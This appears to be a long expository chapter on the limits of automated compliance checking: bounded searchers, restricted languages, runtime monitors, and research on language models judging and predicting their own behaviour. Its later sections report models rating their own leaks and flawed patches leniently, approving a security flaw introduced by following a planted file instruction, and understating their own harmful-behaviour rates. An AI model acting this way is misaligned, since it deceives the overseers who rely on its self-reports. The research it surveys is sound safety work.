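A decider that must handle every possible act will give a wrong answer or no answer for some of them, but developers rarely need one that general. They can limit how long a program may run before the check scores it, restrict the language in which agents write their acts, or check each step just before the agent takes it. All three methods restore guarantees, but only for a narrower question than the original one.

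### A time limit for every candidate

The certifiers and searchers that Moser and colleagues proved impossible had to judge programs that might run forever. Suppose instead that a program p gets T steps. Its bounded score J_T(p) is 1 if it outputs 1 on input 0 within T steps, and 0 otherwise, so anyone can compute the score by running p for T steps. Theorem 3 describes a searcher that uses this score. It considers at most B proposals and gives the generator at most T_E steps to produce each one:

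```
run p for at most T steps to compute J_T(p)
for each of the first B proposals:
    run the generator for at most T_E steps to get the proposal q
    if the generator has not finished, skip this proposal
    run q for at most T steps to compute J_T(q)
    if J_T(q) > J_T(p), return q
report "none found"
```

The searcher always stops. If T and T_E are both a million and B is 100, it simulates at most 201 million steps. Any proposal it returns is an improvement by the bounded score. If the generator produces all B proposals in time and one of them is an improvement, the searcher never reports "none found".

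The contrary program q from Theorem 2 no longer causes an error. It is designed to run the searcher on a list in which q comes first, and then make the searcher's answer wrong. Suppose q could finish within T steps. The searcher would have to simulate q to the end, so it would take at least as many steps as q. But q runs the whole searcher and then produces an output, so q would take more steps than the searcher. These can't both be true, so q doesn't finish within T steps. Its bounded score is therefore 0, and the searcher correctly passes over it.

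A more sophisticated q might predict the searcher's answer without running the searcher. If the prediction were correct, q could defeat the searcher within T steps, which Theorem 3 rules out, so any prediction that q makes in time must be wrong.

If the original q runs past the limit, it eventually finds that the searcher reported "none found", and it then outputs 1. By the unlimited score, q was an improvement that the searcher missed. The time limit replaces the original question with one about the first T steps, but the original question remains as hard as before.

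The limits can differ between programs, as long as the searcher can compute each one before the run begins. For example, it could allow a thousand steps for each character of code. Moser and colleagues also extend the result to agents that interact with an environment, if the number of rounds, the possible actions and observations, and the computing time per round are all limited, and if a program can compute the probabilities and rewards as exact fractions. The expected reward is then a finite sum, though it can be very long, since ten possible observations in each of 20 rounds give up to 10²⁰ histories.

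If a program can only approximate the probabilities or rewards, no procedure can always tell whether one agent's expected reward is higher than another's, because the two might be exactly equal. A gate can still accept an update when the approximations prove that the new agent is better by some fixed margin, but it will miss smaller improvements.

### Rising scores and worsening programs

Proposition 2 shows that every update in a series can raise a program's bounded score while making the program worse at its task. In an example with six tasks, a program passes each task by outputting 1. The bounded score counts the tasks it passes within T steps, and the true score counts those it would pass with unlimited time.

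The original program answers all six tasks correctly but idles for T + 1 steps before each answer, so its measured score is 0. Each update makes the program answer one more task immediately and give a wrong answer to another.

| Program | Tasks passed in time | Tasks passed too late | Tasks failed | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| After update 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
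| After update 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| After update 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

A gate that is sound and complete for the measured score accepts all three updates, which raise the measured score from 0 to 3 but lower the true score from 6 to 3. None of the programs consults the gate or uses its own text, and no adversary is involved, so removing self-reference would not prevent the decline.

With a time limit long enough to include the slow answers, the gate would score the four programs 6, 5, 4 and 3 and refuse the first update. Moser and colleagues recommend keeping a short limit for each round and occasionally retesting with a longer one. They leave open how fast the true score could fall if whatever proposes the updates adapted to the schedule of longer tests.

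### Languages that cannot mention the verdict

A restricted language can make a contrary act impossible to write. Presburger arithmetic is a restricted language for statements about the whole numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. It has addition, comparison, "and", "or", "not", "for every" and "there is", but no multiplication of one variable by another.

Suppose a firm issues vouchers worth $3 and $5, and its rules permit the scheme only if the vouchers can make up every whole-dollar amount above $7. In Presburger arithmetic, the condition is:

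for every x > 7, there are a and b such that x = a + a + a + b + b + b + b + b.

The condition holds, since 8 = 3 + 5, 9 = 3 + 3 + 3 and 10 = 5 + 5, and adding $3 vouchers to these gives every larger amount. A program can settle any statement in this language, including ones with no such shortcut. One method is to write the numbers in binary and build a machine with a fixed amount of memory that reads their digits. To check whether x + y = z, for example, the machine starts from the lowest digit and needs to store only the carry. Words such as "not" and "there is" correspond to standard ways of changing or combining these machines.

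Sifnaios uses acts whose admissibility depends on a Presburger statement as an example of a domain with a total and correct decider. The decider can also certify each verdict with a record of the machine's run. There are infinitely many such acts, and their conditions can concern infinitely many numbers, as the voucher rule does. They can still be checked because the language is too weak to describe the behavior of arbitrary programs, including the decider. Adding ASK, the instruction that returns the verdict on the act containing it, would remove the guarantee of a total and correct decider.

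Practical languages also have to allow for new vocabulary. *CBCL* (O'Connor, 2026) presents a language in which software agents can define new kinds of message while they run. The language starts with eight core kinds, such as "tell" and "ask", and each new kind is a template that expands into core messages. In O'Connor's example, "track-shipment" expands into a "tell" message to a tracking service, containing the package number and route.

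No template may use itself, either directly or through other templates. Otherwise, an attacker could define "bomb" as two uses of "bomb", and 20 rounds of expansion would turn one use into more than a million. An agent checks new templates for such cycles before installing them. The expander makes a single pass and never processes its own output. Other rules limit nesting to 64 levels and expanded messages to 8,192 characters, and forbid changes to the eight core kinds.

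A computer has checked 176 theorems about CBCL in Lean. They include proofs that the parser always finishes and accepts exactly the valid messages, that the cycle test finds every cycle without false alarms, and that new templates always keep the language deterministic context-free. A program can read any such language unambiguously in one pass, using a stack to track nesting. Only 23 of the theorems concern the rules about recursion, size and core messages, while about 100 concern the conversion of messages to text and the claim about the language class. The proofs apply to a model written in Lean. The main implementation is a separate Rust program, which O'Connor tests against a parser extracted from the proofs.

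The guarantees cover the form of messages but, as O'Connor acknowledges, not what they mean or what agents do after reading them. An agent can therefore put the text "The compliance check refused this message" in a valid "tell" message. The parser can process it because whether the message is well formed doesn't depend on any verdict about it, but the firm still has the problem of whether the text is true. The restrictions also mean that a template can't even add up the items on an invoice, so agents have to do that in ordinary code, where the proofs no longer apply.

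### Checking each step as it happens

No program can determine, for all the railway software the engineer might deliver, whether it would ever send a trolley towards people working on the track. But a device at the switch can block any command that would do this. It only has to check the next command, so it doesn't have to classify the software.

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), worked out which rules a monitor can enforce by watching a program's steps and stopping it before a step that would break the rule. Such a rule must meet three conditions:

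- Each run either obeys the rule or breaks it, regardless of what happens in other possible runs.
- Once a run has broken the rule, nothing that happens later can repair it.
- Any run that breaks the rule does so after finitely many steps.

Rules that meet these conditions are safety properties, which require that something bad never happens. For example, a rule might forbid an agent from sending messages after it has read a file. The monitor has to remember only whether the agent has read a file and, if it has, block any attempt to send a message. The monitor must also recognise every way of sending a message, some of which may be hard to find, and the agent must not be able to alter the monitor.

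Some important rules fail the conditions. Whether a program leaks a secret depends partly on what it would have done if the secret had been different, and a single run doesn't show this. A rule that every user eventually gets access to a printer fails because any finite wait might still end with access. A monitor can prevent a seller who has taken a customer's money from doing anything except deliver the service, but it can't make the seller deliver, because the seller may do nothing at all.

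*Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) compares monitoring with two alternatives that act before a program runs. Static analysis accepts or rejects the program. Rewriting changes the program so that it obeys the rule, and must preserve the behaviour of any program that already obeyed it.

| Method | A rule it can enforce | A rule it cannot enforce |
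|---|---|---|
| Static analysis | The program stops within 100 steps | The program never overwrites the part of the disk that starts the computer |
| Monitoring | The program never overwrites the part of the disk that starts the computer | The program behaves as if a secret file did not exist |
| Rewriting | The program behaves as if a secret file did not exist | The program stops on at least one input |

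A rewriter enforces the rule about the secret file by changing the program to omit that file from every list of files it receives. This doesn't affect programs that would have ignored the file, and it prevents the others from reacting to it. The rewriter doesn't have to determine whether a program would have reacted to the file, which no procedure can do for all programs.

Monitoring also removes most of the difficulty with contrary acts. If an agent gets approval to send one message and then tries to send another, the monitor checks the second message too. The monitor still can't give a correct verdict on "The compliance check refused this message", but it can safely block that message as long as sending nothing is admissible.

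### When stopping is inadmissible

Stopping the agent is a safe default for a monitor only if stopping breaks no rule. The financial firm's agent must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days, so doing nothing is sometimes a violation.

Suppose the deadline is 5:00 on the third day. At 4:55 the agent is about to send a disclosure that also contains another client's account details, which the firm's rules forbid. The monitor can let the message through, in which case the firm breaches confidentiality, or stop the agent, in which case the firm misses the deadline. Both responses are inadmissible, although nothing in the case refers to itself.

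Schneider discusses a similar rule, that no user may wait longer than a set number of seconds for a resource. This is a safety property, because a violation happens at a definite moment. A monitor still can't enforce it by stopping the program, because time keeps passing after the program stops. If the rule counted the program's steps instead of seconds, stopping the program would also stop the count.

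The firm could approve a short disclosure in advance and let the monitor send it as the default. If sending it takes ten minutes, the monitor has to take over by 4:50. This default is an action with its own deadline, so it is safe only while the monitor can still carry it out. If the firm's connection to the regulator fails at 4:45, the monitor can no longer send the disclosure.

Hamlen and colleagues point out that a monitor can't enforce a rule that forbids every intervention available to it. Their example is a rule that every program must perform a certain action before it ends. Suppose the action is saving its records, and the monitor can only end programs. When a program is about to end without saving, the monitor can let it end or end it first, and either response breaks the rule. A monitor that could save the records itself could enforce the rule. Hamlen and colleagues therefore count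 a mechanism as enforcing a policy only if it doesn't violate that policy in the process. The Orange Duck's essay puts the same condition on its moral arbitrator.

A monitor can also have an adequate response but learn too late that it needs one. In another of their examples, a program promises never to use a shared resource again, and a service then gives the resource to a second program. The service cannot revoke the first program's access. If the monitor waits until the first program breaks its promise, two programs may already be using the resource. To prevent this, the monitor would have to determine, when the first program makes the promise, whether it will ever use the resource again, which is as hard as the halting problem. If the monitor could block later use, it could accept the promise without predicting whether the program will keep it.

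### How long to deliberate

Somebody has to choose the time limit for a check, and choosing it well also takes time. Suppose a wrong verdict costs a firm 100 units and each minute of checking costs 1. The chance of error is 20% without checking, and each minute of checking halves it. The first minute reduces the expected loss from 20 to 10. The fourth reduces it from 2.5 to 1.25, which still saves more than the minute costs. The fifth would save only 0.625, so the check should stop after four minutes.

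This calculation requires the error rates. If measuring them takes 30 minutes at the same cost per minute, that costs more than the 20 units the firm would expect to lose by not checking at all. Perhaps the firm should first consider whether the measurement is worthwhile, but that takes time too. Lin's *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide* describes the general problem that any decision requires some way of making it, choosing that way is a further decision, and so on. In daily life people stop somewhere, and the problem is to explain what makes stopping rational.

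Economists face a related objection when they model people with limited reasoning ability. It seems inconsistent to assume that someone who can't work out the best act can work out the best procedure for choosing one. Assuming that the person chooses the best procedure for choosing a procedure only moves the difficulty up a level. Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, replies by continuing the regress beyond all the finite levels. The resulting model includes all the options as the agent perceives them, including every way of refining those perceptions by thinking further. Since thinking further is one of the options, the agent must choose whichever option seems best.

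Lipman concludes that modeling limited rationality in this way is consistent. That answers the economists' critics but helps an engineer little with the time limit. A program can't work through infinitely many levels before it acts, and the option that seems best may be a bad one.

The firm can end the regress more simply by measuring the error rates once and using the same limit for many messages. Spread over a thousand similar messages, the 30 minutes come to 0.03 units per message. The firm still has to judge, without another calculation, whether the messages are similar enough and whether the measurement is worth making.

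A sensible limit will also produce some wrong verdicts. Thorstad's *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* pairs the regress with the puzzle that it sometimes seems rational for a limited agent to act irrationally on the basis of rational deliberation. A check that stops after four minutes may refuse a harmless message that it would have cleared with one more minute. The firm may have no reason to change the limit, even though the refusal was a mistake.

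## How language models do when they judge their own outputs

A language model that receives a contrary request still returns text, which is always finite because developers cap the length of its output. The text may be wrong or incomplete, but the contradiction is in the request.

Suppose a developer shows a model a draft message and asks for two lines. On the first, the model must correctly predict whether it will write "approve" or "refuse" on the second. On the second, it must write the opposite of its prediction.

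| First line | Second line | Is the prediction right? | Did the model write the opposite? |
|---|---|---|---|
| approve | refuse | No | Yes |
| refuse | approve | No | Yes |
| approve | approve | Yes | No |
| refuse | refuse | Yes | No |

No row meets both requirements, so a better model couldn't meet them either. The model may also give no verdict because it declines the task or runs out of space after the first line.

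The developer can still predict the second line by first running a copy of the model on the same request, under the same conditions and without random sampling. The copy will write the same second line as the model. Ezra, Weizman and Azaria (2025) point out in *The Self-Execution Benchmark* that a language model has no internal way to run itself this way and can only estimate what it would write. Lloyd's limit on self-prediction applies to methods that must work for every decider, so only experiments can show how well a particular model predicts itself on ordinary questions.

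Few requests are paradoxical in the sense that giving a verdict makes that verdict wrong. If a model wrongly approves code it wrote, the code fails its tests whatever the verdict, so paradox doesn't explain the error. A likely explanation is that the model has the same mistaken belief when it judges the code as when it wrote it. The standard may also be so unclear that careful people would disagree about the right verdict.

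### Statements about each other's truth

Researchers have published few direct tests of liar-type prompts. *Speaking of Language* (2026), which reviews research on how models handle language about language, lists as an open question whether models understand sentences such as "This sentence is short". *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the evidence on self-referential behaviour as mixed and fragmentary. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) used 50 paradoxical prompts, but it asked models to reflect on any inner conflict the puzzles caused, so their replies don't show whether they can recognise a paradox.

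An earlier test, *I am a Strange Dataset* (2024), asked models to complete and judge sentences such as "This sentence has five words." The models scored near chance. They also did badly on similar sentences that don't refer to themselves, so they may have had trouble counting words and naming parts of speech.

Bae (2026), in *Phantom Paradoxes*, separates these possibilities better. One of Bae's examples has three statements:

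- A: "B is true."
- B: "C is false."
- C: "A is false and B is true."

To find out whether A is true, a reader has to check B, then C, then A again, so Kripke's process would leave all three statements without a truth value. But exactly one of the eight possible combinations of truth values is consistent, the one in which A and B are true and C is false.

Bae gave four open models 56 problems of this kind, with four to six statements each. The models had to report whether a given statement was true, false, undetermined, or "inconsistent", meaning it was part of a set with no consistent solution. Every problem had exactly one solution, so "inconsistent" was always wrong. Bae also wrote a second version of each problem, replacing the references that closed a loop with the constants "true" or "false". In the example above, the contents of A and B could both become "true", leaving only C to work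 out. The solution stays the same, but a reader can now reach it step by step.

On average, the models answered "inconsistent" 31 percentage points more often when the problem contained a loop. They gave the right answer to 32% of the problems with loops and 72% of those without. The size of the effect varied widely between models:

| Model | Extra "inconsistent" answers caused by loops, in percentage points |
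|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 57 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 44 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 12 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 12 |

The difference for Llama-3.2-11B is small enough to be chance.

Difficulty alone doesn't explain these errors. In a third version, Bae restated each problem as a list of conditions on bits, with no statements about truth. This version was harder, and the models got only 18% right, yet they answered "inconsistent" 36 points less often than on the loops. They seem to take a loop of truth claims as contradictory when they can't settle it step by step. This rule of thumb is right for the liar sentence but wrong for every loop that has a solution. In 15 of the 56 problems, judging all the statements repeatedly would reach the solution from any starting point, but the models called these problems inconsistent only slightly less often than the others.

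Circular reference therefore contributes to the errors, although none of the 56 problems is a paradox. A firm whose agents audit each other's reports could get false alarms in the same way. A benchmark of only real paradoxes would not reveal these errors, because a model could score well by answering "paradox" to every problem with a circular reference.

Bae suggests restating circular rules as conditions and passing them to a separate solver program. The solver matters because restating the rules makes the models themselves worse at finding real contradictions. On 36 other problems with no solution, the models correctly answered "inconsistent" 64% of the time when the rules were written as loops, but only 16% of the time when they were written as lists of conditions.

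The study has two main limits. When Bae reran 256 prompts one at a time instead of in batches, about a third of the individual answers changed, though the average effect of loops remained. The statements also referred to each other and never to the model's own output, so the study tested reasoning about circular claims rather than self-judgment.

### How well models predict their own behaviour

Developers sometimes ask a model how it would behave, for example whether it would give in to a user who insisted on a wrong answer. Researchers can check the model's prediction by measuring the behaviour in a separate session. The prediction can't affect that session, so a wrong prediction is an ordinary error rather than a paradox.

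Ezra and colleagues tested 15 models in this way. In one test, a model listed five words it associated with a target word. In another session, it had to predict which words from a set of options had appeared in its list. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, judged 63% of the words correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Larger models did somewhat better at predicting which questions they would find harder, ordering about 70% of pairs correctly. Models trained to reason at length before answering had no advantage on this task, although they answered more of the questions correctly.

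The study also asked models whether they would answer each of about 1,000 requests, some of them dangerous. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted this correctly only 32% of the time. But Ezra and colleagues had each model judge whether its own response counted as an answer, so some of the apparent wrong predictions may be errors in that judgment.

Models also struggle to work out what would change their answers. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) asked models to edit an input so that their answer would flip. Explicitly telling them to predict their own behaviour left the overall results largely unchanged.

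*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) reports more favourable evidence. The models tested included GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. One task was to predict a particular word, from the first to the tenth, of an answer the model had not yet written. Another was to identify which of five wordings of a question had produced a given answer. Across the tasks, models generally predicted their own behaviour better than other models predicted it. A gap this large would appear about 2% of the time if there were no real difference.

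Such an advantage doesn't require a model to inspect itself. *Looking Inward* (2024) had already trained models to predict their own answers and found that they outperformed other models trained on the same answers. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), later researchers argued that a model predicts similar models well and is most similar to itself. *Looking Inward* also found no advantage in some cases. A version of Llama 70B trained to predict whether it would change its answer under questioning was right 74.5% of the time, compared with 76.5% for GPT-4o trained to predict the same behaviour of Llama.

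In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) ran a larger test on newer models, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They used nine sets of behavioural tests on topics such as bias, lying under pressure and breaking rules while using tools. For each situation, they measured how often a model behaved in a certain way and compared that rate with several predictions. A correlation of 1 would mean that predicted and measured rates rose and fell exactly in line, and 0 would mean that they had no linear relation.

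| Basis of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The same, given its measured behaviour in other situations | 0.19 |
| The same, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model's answer about AI agents in general, given the exact questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, given the exact questions | 0.35 |
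| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

The last two rows average over several models, which removes some random error, so they don't prove that any single other model predicts the model better than it predicts itself. Comparing individual answers is more informative. When a model was given the exact questions, its predictions about itself had a correlation of 0.27 with its own behaviour and 0.25 with the behaviour of other models, so they matched other models almost as well as they matched the model that made them.

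This wasn't because all the models behaved alike. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that on some tests of whether agents follow policies, nearly all the reliable variation was specific to the individual model. But on tests of ability, the models mostly did poorly on the same subjects, so self-knowledge could add little.

When Blandfort and Pawar gave models only a description of the situation, the models predicted rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. A developer who wants a forecast may therefore get a better one by asking about AI agents in general.

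The two sets of results are compatible, because Naphade and colleagues mostly tested single answers while Blandfort and Pawar tested rates of behaviour across many situations. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that the computation that produces an answer may contain some features of that answer, but that no single computation contains a rate across hundreds of prompts.

Blandfort and Pawar also trained four models on records of the models' own behaviour. This improved some narrow predictions but changed the behaviour that the models were predicting, which they call a fixed-point problem. Suppose a model gives in to pressure 30% of the time, and its developers train it to report that figure. If the training lowers the true rate to 20%, the reported figure is now wrong. Training the model to report 20% may change the rate again. The developers need a figure that stays correct after the model is trained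 to report it, and repeated training may not reach one.

Self-reference causes the difficulty here, because teaching the model the answer can change what the answer should be. Developers can avoid this by leaving the model unchanged and keeping its measured rates in a separate record. In the experiments, an outside model, Claude Sonnet 4, used such records better than the models the records described, with correlations of 0.28 and 0.19 respectively.

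### Going easy on their own work

Self-preference is a judge model's tendency to favour its own outputs over those of other models. *UDA* (2025) compared judges' ratings of their own answers with other judges' ratings of the same answers. On Arena Hard, a collection of difficult requests, the differences ranged from −38% to +90%, so some models underrated their own work. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that telling a judge who wrote an answer can bias it in either direction.

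A judge's own answer may be the best one, so preferring it isn't necessarily a mistake. Chen and colleagues (2025) addressed this by using tasks with answers that a program could check. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) reports that Chen's team found self-preference caused the most trouble when the judge's own answer was wrong. Shared error would produce this pattern, because a model that believes a false answer when it writes it is likely to believe it again when it judges.

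Familiarity may also contribute. Khullar and colleagues cite evidence that judges give higher scores to text they find predictable, and a model's own text is predictable to it. Judges also favour models from their own family. Neither effect requires a judge to recognise itself, so hiding the author's name wouldn't remove them.

Open-ended tasks such as essays have no answer key, so bias is harder to distinguish from a legitimate difference in taste. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) studies such tasks and tries to reduce self-preference by changing the style of the responses and the data used in later training. Even a successful correction would not settle what standard an essay should be judged by.

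Khullar and colleagues avoided most of these complications by keeping the action fixed and changing only where it appeared in the conversation. In one format, a user presented the action to the judge in a new conversation. In another, the action appeared as the judge's own previous turn, and a user then asked for a rating. In a third, the model produced the action and rated it in the same reply. They tested models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.

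In one test, models wrote patches for real software faults and then rated whether the patches were correct. A patch counted as correct if it passed the software's own tests. When models rated patches in a new conversation, a working patch had a 99% chance of getting a higher rating than a failing one. That chance fell to 92% when the patch appeared in the model's previous turn, and to 89% when the model rated the patch in the reply that contained it. It fell mainly because models gave failing patches higher ratings than they did in a new conversation.

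The shift was sometimes much larger. In a simulation involving confidential emails, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a document at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation and at 0 when it had just leaked the document itself. In another setting, a model was five times as likely to approve code with a security flaw when it had just introduced the flaw itself by following an instruction planted in the files it read. Letting the models reason more didn't consistently help.

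In these experiments, telling a judge in a new conversation that it had written the code usually changed its average rating by no more than half a point on the ten-point scale. The bias came from the structure of the conversation, and it was strongest when the model really had written the code. A developer who tested the check only on other models' code could therefore miss the bias. In the patch test, the figure for other models' code was 99% in every format.

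Authorship affects the ratings, but this creates no paradox, because each patch passes or fails its tests whatever rating it gets. The models could also judge the patches, since they judged them well in a new conversation. Khullar and colleagues therefore recommend moving the action and its record into a new conversation before asking for a verdict. This is an easy remedy for the bias they studied, but it doesn't correct mistakes that the model would make in any context. Their tasks were also fairly simple, and they didn't test long working sessions.

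### Correcting an answer without outside help

A model that rates its work too highly might still improve it if asked to look for errors. In *The Mirror Loop*, DeVilling (2025) tested this with three small, older models: GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash. In each of 144 runs, a model did a task in arithmetic, code, explanation or reflection, then revised its answer over ten rounds. In half the runs, it received only its previous answer and an instruction to improve it. In the others, it also received one outside check in the third round, such as a calculation or the verification of a fact.

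DeVilling measured how much of the text changed in each round, on a scale from 0 for no change to 1 for complete replacement. Without an outside check, the average fell from 0.193 in the first two rounds to 0.087 in rounds six and seven, a drop of 55%. The drop was 84% for Claude 3 Haiku, 59% for GPT-4o-mini and 37% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. In the runs with a check, the amount of change rose from 0.148 just before the check to 0.190 just after.

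These figures are weak evidence by themselves, because a model that has found the right answer should also stop changing it. More importantly, accuracy on arithmetic and code didn't improve during the runs without a check, and sometimes fell slightly. The models were rewording their answers without correcting them. However, only 9 of the 24 unchecked runs with GPT-4o-mini settled down by DeVilling's main criterion.

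A model can find an error in its own output without outside information. If it has written 17 × 23 = 381, it can work out 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 3 = 51, add them, and get 391. DeVilling's claim that a system can't reduce its uncertainty without new evidence is therefore too strong. DeVilling treats this as a structural limit and compares it with the theorems of Gödel, Löb and Turing, but those theorems don't imply that a second attempt at a sum will fail.

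Shared error is a simpler but incomplete explanation. A model that overlooked a mistake once is likely to overlook it again, but Tsui and colleagues (2025), cited by Khullar and colleagues, found that models could correct errors from an outside source but failed to correct identical errors in their own outputs. The models were able to fix these mistakes, so the problem was similar to a model's lenient ratings of its own code.

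Running a program or looking up a fact can help with both problems if the check tests the right thing, because the result doesn't depend on the model's opinion of its answer.

### When several judges agree

A developer could also ask several models for a verdict. Suppose four models each wrongly approve 20% of inadmissible acts. All four will approve only 0.16% of those acts if their errors are independent, but 20% if they all make the same errors.

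Rhodes measured this kind of agreement on the earlier question of whether a few lines of code can settle a condition in a rule or a judge is needed. The models were sorting rules rather than their own outputs, but their answers still determine how far anyone should rely on them, because a condition they wrongly assign to code never reaches a judge.

Rhodes collected about 22,000 labels from Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B. The labels covered 832 conditions from six sources, including the EU AI Act, guidance from the American financial regulator FINRA, and the rules of a working credit agent. Rhodes measured agreement between pairs of models on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Pairs scored 0.92 to 0.99 on clear cases but 0.20 to 0.50 on regulatory text.

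On regulatory text, the models erred in different directions. Llama assigned code to 37% of the conditions that needed judgment, while GPT-4o assigned a judge to 74% of the conditions that code could settle. Because their errors differed, the four models were right 97% of the time when they all chose code, but they agreed on only about a fifth of the conditions that code could settle. On the credit agent's rules, all four chose code too readily, and their unanimous labels were right only 83% of the time.

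One of these rules forbids the agent from setting the field "customer_consent_logged" to true without the customer's explicit consent. The agent fills in this field itself, so despite the field's name, a program that reads it can check only what the agent recorded, not whether the customer consented.

Rhodes first tried to catch such mistakes with a second judge, a reference model. A model wrote code for each condition, and Rhodes accepted the code if its verdicts matched the reference model's on a set of cases. Rhodes accepted code for 43 of 173 conditions from the EU AI Act, and 79% of those 43 were suitable for code. This figure is weak evidence that the check works, because the reference model had given the same verdict in every case for 16 of the accepted conditions, and code that always returns one answer can match that perfectly. Of the other 27, only 18 (67%) were suitable for code,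 compared with 62% of all the conditions on which the reference model's verdicts varied.

Agreement with the reference model therefore showed mainly that the code could reproduce that model's verdicts. If the model and the code's author misunderstand a condition in the same way, their verdicts will match and both will be wrong. Asking one model repeatedly has the same weakness, because repetition can expose random misreadings but not a misunderstanding that the model repeats each time. Rhodes had a model extract the relevant facts from the same records five times, and its consistency didn't distinguish conditions that needed judgment from those that didn't.

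Some of the disagreement could come from unclear instructions, so Rhodes also gave the models a detailed procedure with worked examples. They then disagreed on 34% of the conditions in the EU AI Act, down from 65%. But across the regulatory text, only 58% of the 71 labels they newly agreed on were correct. With a different set of equally correct examples, 76% of the newly agreed labels were correct, so the accuracy of the new agreement depended heavily on which examples Rhodes chose.

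An important weakness of these accuracy figures is that a language model also assigned the reference labels for the regulatory text. Rhodes partly addressed this with 53 FINRA rules labelled by a person. Agreement between the models was again low, at 0.34 to 0.48, but this time they all tended to send too much to a judge. The opposing errors that made unanimous labels so accurate may therefore not occur on other texts. Rhodes works for a company, Confidential Core AI, and the paper proposes Rhodes's own method, so independent replication would be valuable. The paper uses "decidable" only as an analogy, so its results don't bear on the impossibility theorems.

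Rhodes's final method uses unanimous labels only to choose which conditions to test first. It then examines the code written for each condition, without asking another model. The code must read only data that the agent can't alter, respond when that data changes, and give the same verdict when the record is reworded. On the credit agent's 73 conditions, these tests accepted 20, of which 17 were right. Unanimous labels alone accepted 41, of which 34 were right. The tests reduced wrong approvals from seven to three but sent many more conditions to a judge, and the share of approvals that were right barely changed. The tests also can't show that the code covers the whole rule. One of the credit agent's rules contained three requirements, and the code written for it checked only one.
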